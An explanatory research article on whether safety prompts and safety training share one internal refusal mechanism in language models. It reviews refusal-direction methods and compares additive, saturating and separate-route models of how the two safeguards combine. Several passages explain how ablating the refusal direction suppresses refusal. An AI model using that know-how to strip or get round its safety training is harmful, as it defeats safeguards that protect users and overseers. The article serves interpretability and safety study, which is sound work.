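# Testing whether safety prompts and safety training share one refusal mechanism inside a language model

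## Refusal inside a language model, and the question of a shared mechanism

Chat assistants built on large language models refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. Developers commonly produce this behaviour with safety training or a safety prompt, and many assistants have both. Safety training is any change to the model's weights (the numbers that fix how it computes) meant to make it refuse harmful requests. A safety prompt is text in the system prompt, ahead of the user's message, that tells the model to behave ethically or to refuse harmful requests. If a trained model already refuses, a safety prompt may strengthen the same internal state that training set up, or it may act on a different state that also leads to refusal.

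Whether safety prompts and safety training share a mechanism affects how much a developer gains by using both. If they act on the same internal state, adding one may help little where the other already has a strong effect, and a failure of that state would disable both safeguards. If they act on separate states, one could still work when the other fails.

Refusal rates alone cannot show whether safety prompts and safety training share a mechanism. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with training on models that can answer by marking a point or a box in an image. For the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, a general instruction to refuse dangerous or unethical requests raised refusal of harmful marking requests on one benchmark from 9.7 to 31.0 percent. Fine-tuning that included example refusals raised it to 96.5 percent. The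 prompt may have weakly affected the same internal state that fine-tuning affected strongly, or it may have affected something else. The refusal rates are consistent with both explanations, and the paper's internal analysis covers only the fine-tuning.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) draws somewhat more from behaviour by using signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer distinguishes two kinds of case from how readily the observer says "yes". Different system prompts mostly changed how readily models refused, and had less effect on how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. This hints that the prompts make models more inclined to refuse in general, more than they improve recognition of harm, but the study does not identify the mechanism. To do that, researchers have to look at what the model computes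 as it produces its answer.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model, and each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each token by itself. Neither part replaces the vector; each computes an update and adds it on. With x for a token's vector as it enters a layer, the scheme that Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* comes to this:

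h = x + Attention(x and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

next x = h + MLP(h)

The running sum is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. A refusal begins at this step, when "I'm sorry" becomes more likely than the opening of a helpful answer. Researchers therefore usually measure activations at the last token of the prompt or a few tokens before it. By then the model has processed the request but written nothing, and attention could have brought in information from all the earlier text, including the system prompt.

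### Changing the input and changing the weights

A safety prompt adds tokens to the start of the input, and attention at each layer can carry information from them into the tokens of the user's request. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect disappears when it is removed.

Safety training changes the matrices inside the attention and MLP parts, so that the same tokens produce different updates. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) lists supervised instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, constitutional AI and preference-based optimisation as the common methods. In constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles and have a model judge or revise answers against them, which produces the training data. The same ethical sentence can be used in a safety prompt, where it is part of the input at every request, or in a constitution, where it shapes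 the weights and need not appear in the input.

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) proves that vector and matrix updates can reproduce the effect of a prompt on the standard transformer architecture described above. These updates differ from token to token, and the paper then combines them into a lasting change to the weights. A weight change can therefore, in principle, have the same effect as a safety prompt. The proof does not suggest that ordinary safety training must produce a similar change, so whether it does is an empirical question.

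### The refusal direction

To compare safety prompts with safety training, researchers need something to measure inside the model. They usually take this measure from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). An earlier post about the project, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, explains how the team arrived at it. They first looked for the particular neurons and attention heads that produce refusal, but found only the rough outlines of a circuit. They then turned to a coarser hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful requests produce one intermediate feature, which leads to refusal. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should cause refusal.

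The recipe is short. Run the model on a set of harmful instructions and on an equal number of harmless ones, record the activations at the last token, average each group, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

A single activation reflects much besides harm, including the topic, the language and the chat formatting. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's cancels whatever the groups have in common, and averaging tends to remove the peculiarities of individual requests. The resulting direction, r, reflects anything that systematically separates the groups, which is broader than refusal. In a trained model, the harmful requests are mostly also the ones it refuses, so r may mix the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead groups prompts by whether the model refused them, and subtracts the mean for those it did not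 refuse from the mean for those it did.

The subtraction gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position. Chhabra and colleagues, following the original procedure, test the candidates and choose the one that best suppresses refusal of harmful prompts when removed and best elicits refusal of harmless prompts when added. A refusal direction therefore has to affect whether the model refuses, as well as distinguish the two groups of prompts.

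Dividing r by its length gives a vector u of length one that points the same way:

u = r / |r|

Three operations use it. Here u · x means multiplying the matching entries of u and x and summing the results.

Projection: p = u · x

Addition: x′ = x + αu

Directional ablation: x′ = x − (u · x)u

An activation's projection is a single number, its distance along the direction u. Addition moves the activation along u by an amount α. Directional ablation subtracts the activation's component along u, which makes the projection zero and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged.

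Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands, with a harmless mean of (1, 2) and a harmful mean of (4, 6). Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and u = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of the harmless mean is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and that of the harmful mean is 7.2. A new harmful request with activation (5, 5) has a projection of 7, close to the harmful average. Ablation turns it into (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0. A harmless request with activation (3, 0.5) has a projection of 2.2. Adding 5u moves it to (6, 4.5) and raises its projection to 7.2, the harmful average, but the activation still differs from the harmful mean of (4, 6).

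In this example, the average harmless request has a projection of 2.2, so ablation, which sets the projection to zero, pushes an activation past the harmless group. Affine accounts of refusal, which *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) lists alongside linear ones, allow for a reference point other than zero. Shayegani and colleagues rescale the projection so that the harmless mean is 0 and the harmful mean is 1. On that scale, the request at (5, 5) scores 0.96.

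### What the original experiments found

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Ablating it made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

For ablation, the earlier post describes removing the direction at every layer and token position, which prevents later layers from restoring it. The researchers tested this on 100 harmful instructions, counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to judge whether the answers were safe. For addition, they used 128 harmless instructions and added the direction only at the layer it came from, at its average strength on harmful prompts. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning on the ground that doing so would be unethical. The ablation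 results are evidence that refusal depends on the direction, while the addition results suggest that the direction can trigger refusal by itself. To establish a shared mechanism, one would want both kinds of evidence under safety prompting as well as after safety training.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding refusal directions generally raised refusal, but by amounts that varied a good deal between model families. Despite the name "refusal direction", the post makes no claim about what the direction represents, and allows that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing a person would recognise. So if a safety prompt raises the projection, the model may be treating the request as more dangerous, or it may just be closer to refusing. *Minionese* (2026) reviews later work that found more structure, including cones of directions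 that can each mediate refusal and a separate direction for harmfulness.

### Prompt shift and training shift

Whether safety prompts and safety training share one refusal mechanism can now be tested by comparing two differences in activations. The notation a(weights, prompt) means the activation on a given request, at a fixed layer and token position.

Prompt shift = average over requests of [a(trained, safety prompt) − a(trained, no safety prompt)]

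Training shift = average over requests of [a(trained, no safety prompt) − a(untrained, no safety prompt)]

The prompt shift is measured with the weights fixed, and the training shift with the input fixed. The prompt shift can also be measured in the model without safety training, and the training shift with the safety prompt in place, so a full comparison needs all four combinations of weights and prompt.

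In the example with u = (0.6, 0.8), a prompt shift of (1.2, 1.6) has length 2 and raises the projection by 2, so it lies wholly along the refusal direction. A training shift of (0, 2.5) also raises the projection by 2, but it moves activations 1.5 units at right angles to u as well. The two shifts look identical if only the projection is measured. A prompt shift of (−1.6, 1.2), again of length 2, leaves the projection unchanged. If a prompt with that shift still made the model refuse more, it would have to work in another way, perhaps by altering the readout, the later computation that turns a projection into a decision to refuse. Training can also alter the readout by changing the weights of the later layers, and a shift measured at one earlier layer would not show that change.

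*Risk and Refusal* (2026) studies a prompt shift, though one with the opposite sign. It compares projections on the same disclosures of suicidal thoughts with and without guidance from clinicians in the prompt, and estimates how much the guidance lowers the projection on average. It then subtracts that amount when the guidance is absent and adds it back when the guidance is present, to test whether refusal changes accordingly. The same design would suit a safety prompt.

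Training shifts are harder to measure cleanly. A chat model normally receives its input in a chat template, which marks the system's and the user's turns, while the base model it came from usually receives raw text. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, points out that subtracting one model's activations from the other's therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of formatting. Giving both models the same template solves only part of the problem, because much of the remaining shift is common to harmful and harmless inputs. When Nakamura also subtracted the shift on harmless inputs, the leading direction of the remainder came much closer to the refusal direction. The average cosine between the two, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, rose from between 0.18 and 0.39 to between 0.50 and 0.86 across three model families.

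Applying that subtraction to prompts could hide a large effect. If a safety prompt pushed every request toward refusal by the same amount, subtracting the shift on harmless requests would erase the shift on harmful ones. The behavioural evidence in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* makes such a uniform push plausible, so it seems safer to report the two shifts separately.

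The test also has to specify which model the refusal direction u comes from. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that post-training changes this direction, so a u taken from the trained model may fit the untrained one badly.

Researchers in this area also often use probes and activation patching. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the model uses it. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to test which ones produce an effect.

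In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used patching to test whether context and training share a mechanism for another behaviour, giving up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. They induced this behaviour in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B either by fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples or, without training, by placing eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question. Patching eight attention heads undid 54 to 73 percent of the changed answers in the models tuned on such examples. Patching six heads from the same circuit undid about half of the changes caused by the dialogue. Context and training therefore produce this behaviour partly through the same components, but those heads do not account for a sizeable share of the changed answers.

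## What shared and separate mechanisms predict when prompt and training are combined

To test whether two causes share a mechanism, researchers often apply both and measure the combined effect. They usually reason that a shared pathway has a limited total effect, while separate pathways each contribute their full effect. A combined effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects therefore suggests a shared mechanism, and one equal to the sum suggests separate mechanisms.

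The test needs refusal measured on the same requests under four conditions: neither safeguard, the prompt only, training only, and both. The interaction is

interaction = (both − training only) − (prompt only − neither)

This measure compares the prompt's effect on a trained model with its effect on an untrained one. Zero means the effects of prompt and training add, a negative value means their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and a positive value, often called synergy, means it is larger.

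Additivity doesn't reliably show whether a safety prompt and safety training share a mechanism, because a fully shared mechanism can be exactly additive and two separate mechanisms can produce a combined effect smaller than the sum of their individual effects. Writing the possible mechanisms as equations makes this clear.

### One shared direction with a linear readout

Suppose the prompt and the training both raise the projection on the refusal direction, and the readout is linear:

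projection = starting value + increase from prompt + increase from training

log-odds of refusal = c + k × projection

Here c and k are constants. For a refusal rate R, the log-odds are ln(R / (1 − R)), so log-odds of 0 mean that the model refuses half the time, and each additional unit multiplies the odds of refusal by about 2.7. For example, if k is 1 and the prompt raises the projection by 2 while training raises it by 3, the two together raise the log-odds by 5. Their effects add even though both act through the same projection, so we cannot infer separate mechanisms from additivity alone.

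Refusal rates complicate interpretation further, because the same mechanism can produce any of the three patterns, depending on the log-odds of refusal with neither safeguard (the baseline).

| Baseline log-odds | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both | Prompt adds, untrained model | Prompt adds, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 46.2 points | 10.1 points |
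| −2.5 | 7.6% | 37.8% | 62.2% | 92.4% | 30.2 points | 30.2 points |
| −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 26.9% | 1.6 points | 22.2 points |

At baseline log-odds of −1, the prompt appears to lose most of its effect after training. At −6, it appears almost useless before training but effective afterward. At −2.5, the effects of the prompt and training add exactly, so the usual inference would wrongly treat the mechanisms as separate. The curve that converts log-odds into rates is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the same change in log-odds changes the rate by different amounts depending on the baseline. Blatantly harmful requests may start much closer to refusal than disguised ones, so the choice of benchmark could determine whether two safeguards appear redundant or synergistic.

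Log-odds are more likely than refusal rates to reflect what happens inside the model. A language model gives each candidate token a score that depends linearly on the final, normalised activation, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The log-odds of one token against another are the difference between their scores, so they are also linear in that activation. However, a refusal direction usually comes from a middle layer, and later layers may not pass it on linearly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the switch to a refusal opening as a threshold in a competition between tokens rather than a linear readout.

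In eight models, *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) added 1.5 times the model's own typical shift along a refusal-related direction to otherwise unchanged requests. Refusal rose by 4 to 39 percentage points, and adding half as much always had a smaller effect. This increase with the size of the shift is consistent with both a linear readout and many curved ones.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested additivity more directly, though on personas instead of refusal and without a training condition. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements, some of them typical of a psychopath or a narcissist. They pushed it toward the persona by placing up to 128 example answers in the context, and also by adding a persona direction to its activations.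 One formula described the joint effect:

log-odds of a persona answer = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the added direction. The other symbols are fitted constants, including α, which makes each additional example count slightly less. For strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The formula stopped working when m became too large.

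Bigelow and colleagues interpret the examples as evidence and the added direction as a change in the model's prior belief. On this account, the two are added together. One could call such a system separate because its inputs differ, or shared because they contribute to one total, and additivity would not show which description is more useful.

### Saturation and ceiling effects

Now suppose the projection onto the direction is capped at 3.5 units above its starting value. The prompt alone still adds 2 and training alone still adds 3, but together they add 3.5 instead of 5. At a baseline of −1, the combined refusal rate is 92.4 percent, compared with 98.2 percent without the cap. At a baseline of −6, it is 7.6 percent, compared with 26.9 percent without the cap.

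The usual inference assumes this case, but refusal rates can mislead even here. At the baseline of −6, the prompt raises the refusal rate by 1.6 points in the untrained model and 2.8 points in the trained one. The larger increase in the trained model looks like mild synergy, even though the direction is saturating.

The opposite mistake, reading a ceiling effect as saturation, is probably more common. With no cap and a baseline of −1, the prompt still raises the projection by its full 2 units after training, but it adds only 10 points to the refusal rate, which is already at 88 percent and has little room to rise. The ceiling effect is a limit of the measurement and saturation is a limit of the mechanism, but someone who sees only the refusal rate can't tell them apart.

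In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) added each of 11 refusal-related directions to the activations of three chat models. They built their test set so that the unsteered models refused half of the prompts that called for refusal and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, at the reported strength, refusal rose to between 92 and 100 percent on the prompts that called for it and between 93 and 100 percent on the harmless ones. The refusal rates flattened, but the projection at the steered layer cannot have done so, because it rises in exact proportion to the strength of the addition. Either the rates hit their ceiling or some later computation saturated.

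Refusal counts give poor estimates of log-odds when the refusal rate is near 100 percent. If a model refuses 100 requests out of 100, the estimated log-odds are infinite, and researchers can't tell whether the prompt added anything. They can reduce this problem by choosing requests on which the refusal rate with both prompt and training stays well below 100 percent, or by using the model's token probabilities instead of counts.

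### Two separate routes to refusal

Suppose instead that the prompt and the training each trigger refusal by their own route, and that either route is enough. If the prompt's route works with probability P and the training's with probability T, independently, the model complies only when both fail:

refusal rate = 1 − (1 − P)(1 − T)

With P = 0.5 and T = 0.6, the combined refusal rate is 0.8. The sum would be 1.1, but a rate cannot exceed 1, so the refusal rates from separate routes cannot always be additive.

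They fall short in log-odds too. If the model sometimes refuses without either safeguard, the formula becomes

compliance with both = (compliance with prompt only × compliance with training only) / compliance with neither

At the baseline of −1, the compliance rates are 73.1 percent with neither safeguard, 26.9 percent with the prompt and 11.9 percent with training. The formula gives 4.4 percent with both, or a refusal rate of 95.6 percent. In log-odds, the combined effect is 4.1, while the separate effects add up to 5. Independent routes always give a combined effect on log-odds below the sum of the separate effects, as long as the baseline refusal rate is above zero and each safeguard raises it.

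On the log-odds scale, the effects of the prompt and training add exactly if they act through one shared direction with a linear readout. If they act through two independent routes, their combined effect falls short of the sum, which looks like saturation. The usual inference, that additivity means separate mechanisms and a shortfall means a shared one, is therefore backwards in these two cases.

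A capped direction can also give the same result as separate routes. At a baseline of −1, both give 95.6 percent if the cap is moved from 3.5 to 4.1 units. At a baseline of −6, separate routes give 6.2 percent, and the cap would have to be at 3.3 units to match. Because the matching cap differs between baselines, testing requests with different baselines could distinguish the two mechanisms, but only if the cap stays the same distance above the baseline for every request, which nobody has established.

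Shared and separate mechanisms are hard to tell apart when training is strong, because their predictions for the combination differ little. Shayegani and colleagues measured rates of 9.7 percent at the start, 31.0 percent with the prompt and 96.5 percent after fine-tuning. If these are treated as probabilities for a typical request, separate routes predict 97.3 percent for the combination and a linear shared direction predicts 99.1 percent. A cap that training had already reached would leave the rate at 96.5 percent. Distinguishing 97.3 from 99.1 percent would take several hundred requests, before allowing for error in the three starting figures.

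### Averaging over unlike requests

The formula for separate routes assumes that they fail independently, which separate mechanisms may not do. Suppose each route catches 90 percent of blatant requests and 10 percent of disguised ones, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of both. Each route catches 50 percent overall, so applying the formula to the totals predicts that the combination will catch 75 percent. Applying it within each group instead gives 99 and 19 percent, for an average of 59 percent. The combined rate is lower because both routes tend to miss disguised requests, even though they are separate. For a developer, this overlap may matter as much as whether the routes share a direction.

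Averaging also distorts the results for a shared direction. Suppose half the requests in a benchmark have baseline refusal log-odds of −1 and half have −6, and the prompt adds 2 to each while training adds 3. The average refusal rates are 13.6 percent with neither safeguard, 37.5 percent with the prompt, 46.4 percent with training and 62.6 percent with both. Converting these averages to log-odds gives the prompt an effect of 1.34 on the untrained model and 0.66 on the trained one. The effects appear to saturate, even though they add exactly for each request. It is safer to calculate log-odds for each request before averaging.

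### A readout that training changes

Training might strengthen the readout without changing the projection, while the prompt changes the projection. Training would then raise k in the log-odds equation.

If c is −4 and a request starts with a projection of 3, the untrained model, with k = 1, has log-odds of −1. The prompt raises the projection to 5 and the log-odds to 1. Training doubles k, so without the prompt the log-odds are −4 + 2 × 3 = 2. The separate effects are +2 and +3, as before. With both, the log-odds are −4 + 2 × 5 = 6, a combined effect of 7, and the refusal rate is 99.8 percent. If c is −9, the baseline falls to −6, and the refusal rate with both safeguards is 73.1 percent, compared with the 26.9 percent that a linear shared direction predicts.

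The effects of the prompt and training multiply once c is subtracted from the log-odds. The remaining values are 3 with neither safeguard, 5 with the prompt alone, 6 with training alone and 10 with both. The prompt multiplies the starting value by 5/3, training multiplies it by 2, and the two together multiply it by 10/3.

Harmless requests provide another test. With c still at −4 and a harmless request whose projection is 0, raising k alone has no effect, so the trained and untrained models both refuse 1.8 percent of the time. Adding the prompt raises refusal to 11.9 percent in the untrained model and 50 percent in the trained one. A developer who tested training without a safety prompt would therefore miss the over-refusal that appears once the prompt is added. With a linear shared direction, training alone would raise refusal of this request to 26.9 percent.

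Training could also change c, which works like the threshold for refusing. Raising c by 3 gives the same refusal rates and log-odds as the linear shared direction, at every baseline. Here the prompt raises the projection, while training changes what the model does with it. Distinguishing this from a shared direction requires measuring the projection, because behaviour in the four conditions would be the same.

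### What psychologists learned from the same inference

Saul Sternberg gave psychology its standard version of the test in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). His additive-factor method treats a reaction time as the sum of the durations of successive mental stages. If blurring an image lengthens only perception, and offering more options lengthens only the decision, the two delays should add. If the combined delay differs from the sum, the two changes probably affect the same stage.

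McClelland challenged the assumption of successive stages in 1979. In his cascade model, all components run continuously and pass on partial results. Two factors that change the speed of different components should still have additive effects, while two that change the speed of the same component tend to interact. The cascade model therefore weakens the conclusion that the components work one after another more than it weakens the conclusion that they are distinct. Miller, van der Ham and Sanders (1995), in *Overlapping stage models and reaction time additivity*, found additivity in many other overlapping models, including some with thresholds and nonlinear transformations, and recommended examining more than average reaction times.

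Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, concedes that additivity supports separate stages without implying them. But he argues that every rival model known to produce additivity still contains distinct processes, with each factor affecting only one of them. One proposed counterexample used a single process to simulate the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in. Sternberg checked its output and found that a difference that should have stayed constant across five levels of colour saturation if the effects were additive varied between 1.00 and 1.77.

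His defence is more compatible with the linear shared direction than it may seem. The prompt might reach the direction through attention heads that read the system prompt, and training might reach it through altered MLP weights. The two contributions would then be separate until they meet, and additivity would be a sign of that separation. But they would share everything after that point, and additivity has no bearing on this later part, which matters most to a developer who wants a backup.

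Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, distinguishes pure measures, which reflect one process, from composite measures, such as reaction time, which mix contributions from several. A researcher using a composite measure usually has to test a rule for combining those contributions along with the claim that the processes are separate. Refusal rate is a composite measure, but the projection and the strength of the readout might be purer ones. If the prompt changed only the projection and training changed only the readout, that would be much better evidence of separate mechanisms than any pattern in the refusal rates.

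### Interactions that disappear under rescaling

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made the general argument about scales. He imagined a memory experiment where recall drops more over time in one condition than in another, which seems to show faster forgetting. But researchers care about the quality of the stored information and observe only the probability of recall. Loftus drew four curves that could relate recall to information quality. The interaction kept its direction under two of them, vanished under the third and reversed under the fourth.

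In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) use driving to illustrate how equal increases in speed can save unequal amounts of time. On a 100 km trip, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 instead of 60 saves only about 14. They regard ceiling and floor effects as just one form of this problem, which also occurs in the middle of a scale.

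Only a crossover interaction remains under every rescaling of refusal rates that preserves their order. A crossover would occur if, for example, a safety prompt raised refusal in an untrained model and lowered it in a trained one. We would normally expect the prompt and the training each to raise refusal, with or without the other. In that case, some order-preserving rescaling will always remove an interaction in the four refusal rates.

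More conditions help a little. Suppose an experiment crosses no, partial and full training with no, mild and strong prompts. If the effects add on some scale, then two facts about the order of the results imply a third:

- Full training with a mild prompt gives more refusal than partial training with a strong prompt.
- Partial training with no prompt gives more refusal than no training with a mild prompt.
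- Therefore, full training with no prompt must give more refusal than no training with a strong prompt.

Adding the first two inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives the third. Loftus shows nine probabilities that pass this test, then changes one from 0.40 to 0.55 so that they fail. If the test fails, no rescaling can make the effects additive.

All the mechanisms described above pass this test. With a linear shared direction, the increases from the prompt and from training add, and a cap only limits the total, which can produce ties. With separate routes, the compliance rates multiply, so their logarithms add. A changed readout multiplies the projection by k, and if both are positive, their logarithms add. The order of the refusal rates therefore cannot distinguish these mechanisms, however many strengths of prompt and training an experiment includes. To distinguish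 them, a researcher needs either a good reason to trust a particular scale or a measurement from inside the model.

### Double mutants and drug combinations

Geneticists make a similar inference by comparing organisms that have a disabling mutation in one gene, in another, or in both. *A tale of two serines* explains how they usually interpret the results for yeast exposed to radiation. If the double mutant is no more sensitive than the more sensitive single mutant, the genes probably belong to one pathway. If its sensitivity is the sum of the single mutants' sensitivities, the genes may act independently on different kinds of damage. If it is much more sensitive than either single mutant, the genes probably deal with the same damage through independent pathways.

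*Topological Structure of Epigenetic Forests in Flower Morphogenesis* gives a clear example of the single-pathway result. Two flower-development genes, *AP3* and *PI*, are both needed for one function. Once *PI* is removed, removing *AP3* as well does not further change the overall pattern of developmental states.

Double mutants are easiest to interpret when a mutation removes a gene's function completely, and *The Wnt Pathway Controls Cell Death Engulfment, Spindle Orientation, and Migration* notes how much the interpretation depends on having such mutations. If the first mutation leaves some function, a second mutation in the same pathway can do further harm, making it look as though two pathways are involved. Safety prompts and safety training usually resemble these partial mutations, because each moves the model only part of the way toward refusal. Directional ablation comes closer to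 a complete loss of function.

Even a clear numerical result can be ambiguous. *EFN-4/Ephrin converges with SAX-3/Robo, UNC-6/Netrin, and Heparan Sulfate Proteoglycan signaling* studies cell migration in worms and uses p1 + p2 − p1p2, the formula for separate routes multiplied out, as the expected rate of defects in double mutants. An observed rate that matches this can, according to the paper, mean either the same pathway or unrelated ones. According to *Genetic Evidence for Roles of Yeast Mitotic Cyclins at Single-Stranded Gaps*, synergy doesn't rule out a shared pathway either.

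*Condition-specific genetic interaction maps reveal crosstalk* found that a model with both additive and multiplicative effects described a yeast stress response better than simple addition or simple multiplication, neither of which fitted the data. The multiplicative effects could represent steps along one pathway, each scaling the output of the step before. A changed readout would scale a prompt's effect in the same way.

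Pharmacologists have two main rules for what a pair of drugs should do if they don't interact. Bliss independence uses the separate-routes formula, as *What is synergy?* sets out. Loewe additivity compares doses instead. *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence* gives its condition as

(dose of A used / dose of A needed alone) + (dose of B used / dose of B needed alone) = 1

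where "needed alone" means the dose that would produce the same effect without the other drug. Half the required dose of each drug should thus do as much as a full dose of either.

*The many dimensions of combination therapy* describes a researcher who means to add a second drug but accidentally adds more of the first. A drug can't interact with itself, so the result ought to count as no interaction. Loewe additivity meets this requirement, but Bliss independence does not. Bliss fails in the same way for refusal if a push of +2 log-odds is applied twice along a linear shared direction. From a baseline of −6 log-odds, the refusal rate rises from 0.2 percent to 1.8 percent after one push and 11.9 percent after two, while the Bliss formula predicts 3.3 percent after two. A researcher who relied on Bliss would conclude that the push was strongly synergistic with itself.

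Loewe additivity also avoids the rescaling problem, because it compares doses that produce equal responses, and those doses stay the same under any order-preserving change of the response scale. But it requires a meaningful scale for the doses. For an added direction, the obvious scale is its strength, and for training, the number of steps or examples is a rough one. A safety prompt has no such scale, because nobody knows how to define half of an ethical instruction.

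*The many dimensions of combination therapy* concludes that neither rule applies universally, because each assumes a particular way for the drugs to act. A pharmacologist who knows from other work which targets two drugs act on can choose the rule accordingly. For prompts and training, whether they act on the same target is the question being tested, so choosing a rule in advance would assume the answer.

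### Predictions side by side

For every mechanism in the table, the prompt alone adds 2 log-odds and training alone adds 3, so the mechanisms differ only in the combined effect. Separate routes and a changed readout can produce the same pattern in the projection, since in both cases the prompt may raise it while training does not. The combined effect on log-odds is then greater than the sum of +5 for one mechanism and smaller for the other.

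| Mechanism | Refusal rate with both, baseline −1 | Refusal rate with both, baseline −6 | Combined effect on log-odds | Projection on the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction, linear readout | 98.2% | 26.9% | +5, equal to the sum | Prompt and training both raise it, and the increases add |
| Shared direction with a cap of 3.5 | 92.4% | 7.6% | +3.5, below the sum | Prompt and training both raise it, but by less together than the sum |
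| Two independent routes | 95.6% | 6.2% | +4.1 or +3.3 depending on the baseline, below the sum | Only the safeguard whose route uses this direction raises it |
| Training strengthens the readout, prompt raises its input | 99.8% | 73.1% | +7, above the sum | Only the prompt raises it, by the same amount before and after training |

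## What a safety prompt changes in the activations

If a safety prompt shares a refusal direction with safety training, adding the prompt should increase the activations' projection onto that direction. Researchers can check this before they measure anything about training.

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, ran the first direct study of what safety prompts do to activations. They considered two explanations of why such prompts work. The first is that the model is poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the prompt helps it do so. The second is that the model can already tell them apart but often complies with harmful ones anyway, and the prompt makes refusal more likely.

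### Recognition or readiness

To test these explanations, Zheng and colleagues needed harmful and harmless requests that were otherwise similar. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions that shared a verb, such as constructing a false narrative and constructing a sturdy bridge. They discarded pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused, checked the rest by hand, and kept 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions of almost equal average length. Eight open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each answered every question 20 times without a safety prompt and 20 times with each of three safety prompts: the official Llama 2 prompt, a shortened version of it, and the official Mistral prompt. The researchers estimated the probability of refusal as the share of refusals in each set of 20 answers.

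The researchers recorded the activation of the last input token at the top layer. They reduced these activations to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They ran PCA on all four prompt conditions together and plotted the activations along the two leading directions. They then used logistic regression to draw two straight boundaries on the plot, one between harmful and harmless questions and one between points with high and low refusal probabilities. Their refusal direction is perpendicular to the refusal boundary and points to where the predicted probability of refusal rises fastest. They derived it from refusal rates, unlike the harmful-minus-harmless direction of Arditi and colleagues.

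The activations for harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably increase the separation. The three prompts moved the activations in similar directions, usually partly along the refusal direction, and most clearly so for harmful questions. The prompts also made most of the models refuse more harmless questions. Zheng and colleagues therefore concluded that safety prompts make models more ready to refuse, rather than better at recognizing harmful questions.

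### Limits of the top-layer evidence

The observed movement along the refusal direction is correlational, and at the top layer it is almost inevitable. The model converts the top-layer activation directly into token probabilities, so a prompt that makes "I cannot" a more likely opening must move that activation toward "I cannot". This would happen even if the prompt and training produced refusals by separate routes, because every route has to affect the output. To test whether the prompt uses the same refusal direction as training, researchers need to measure the middle layers, where they usually find that direction.

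Another difficulty is that Zheng and colleagues fitted the direction on activations with and without safety prompts together, and those with prompts had higher refusal rates. Logistic regression could therefore give weight to anything that distinguishes the two sets, including the mere presence of a long system prompt. Movement along the direction would then partly reflect how they fitted it. Fitting the direction only on unprompted activations, then projecting the prompted ones onto it, would avoid this.

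Movement along the refusal direction was only part of the prompts' effect. The two-dimensional map captures between 23 percent (CodeLlama) and 55 percent (Llama 2) of the variation in the activations. The similarity between the movements the three prompts caused is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the short prompt is the opening of the Llama 2 prompt and the Mistral prompt contains much the same requests in other words. All three also include a request to be helpful, so some of the shared movement may be unrelated to safety.

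A ceiling effect weakens the case against the idea that safety prompts help models recognise harm. The questions were unambiguous, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, and a straight line separated most of the harmful ones from the harmless ones before any prompt was added. Even if a prompt helped models recognise disguised harm, these questions would have been unlikely to reveal it.

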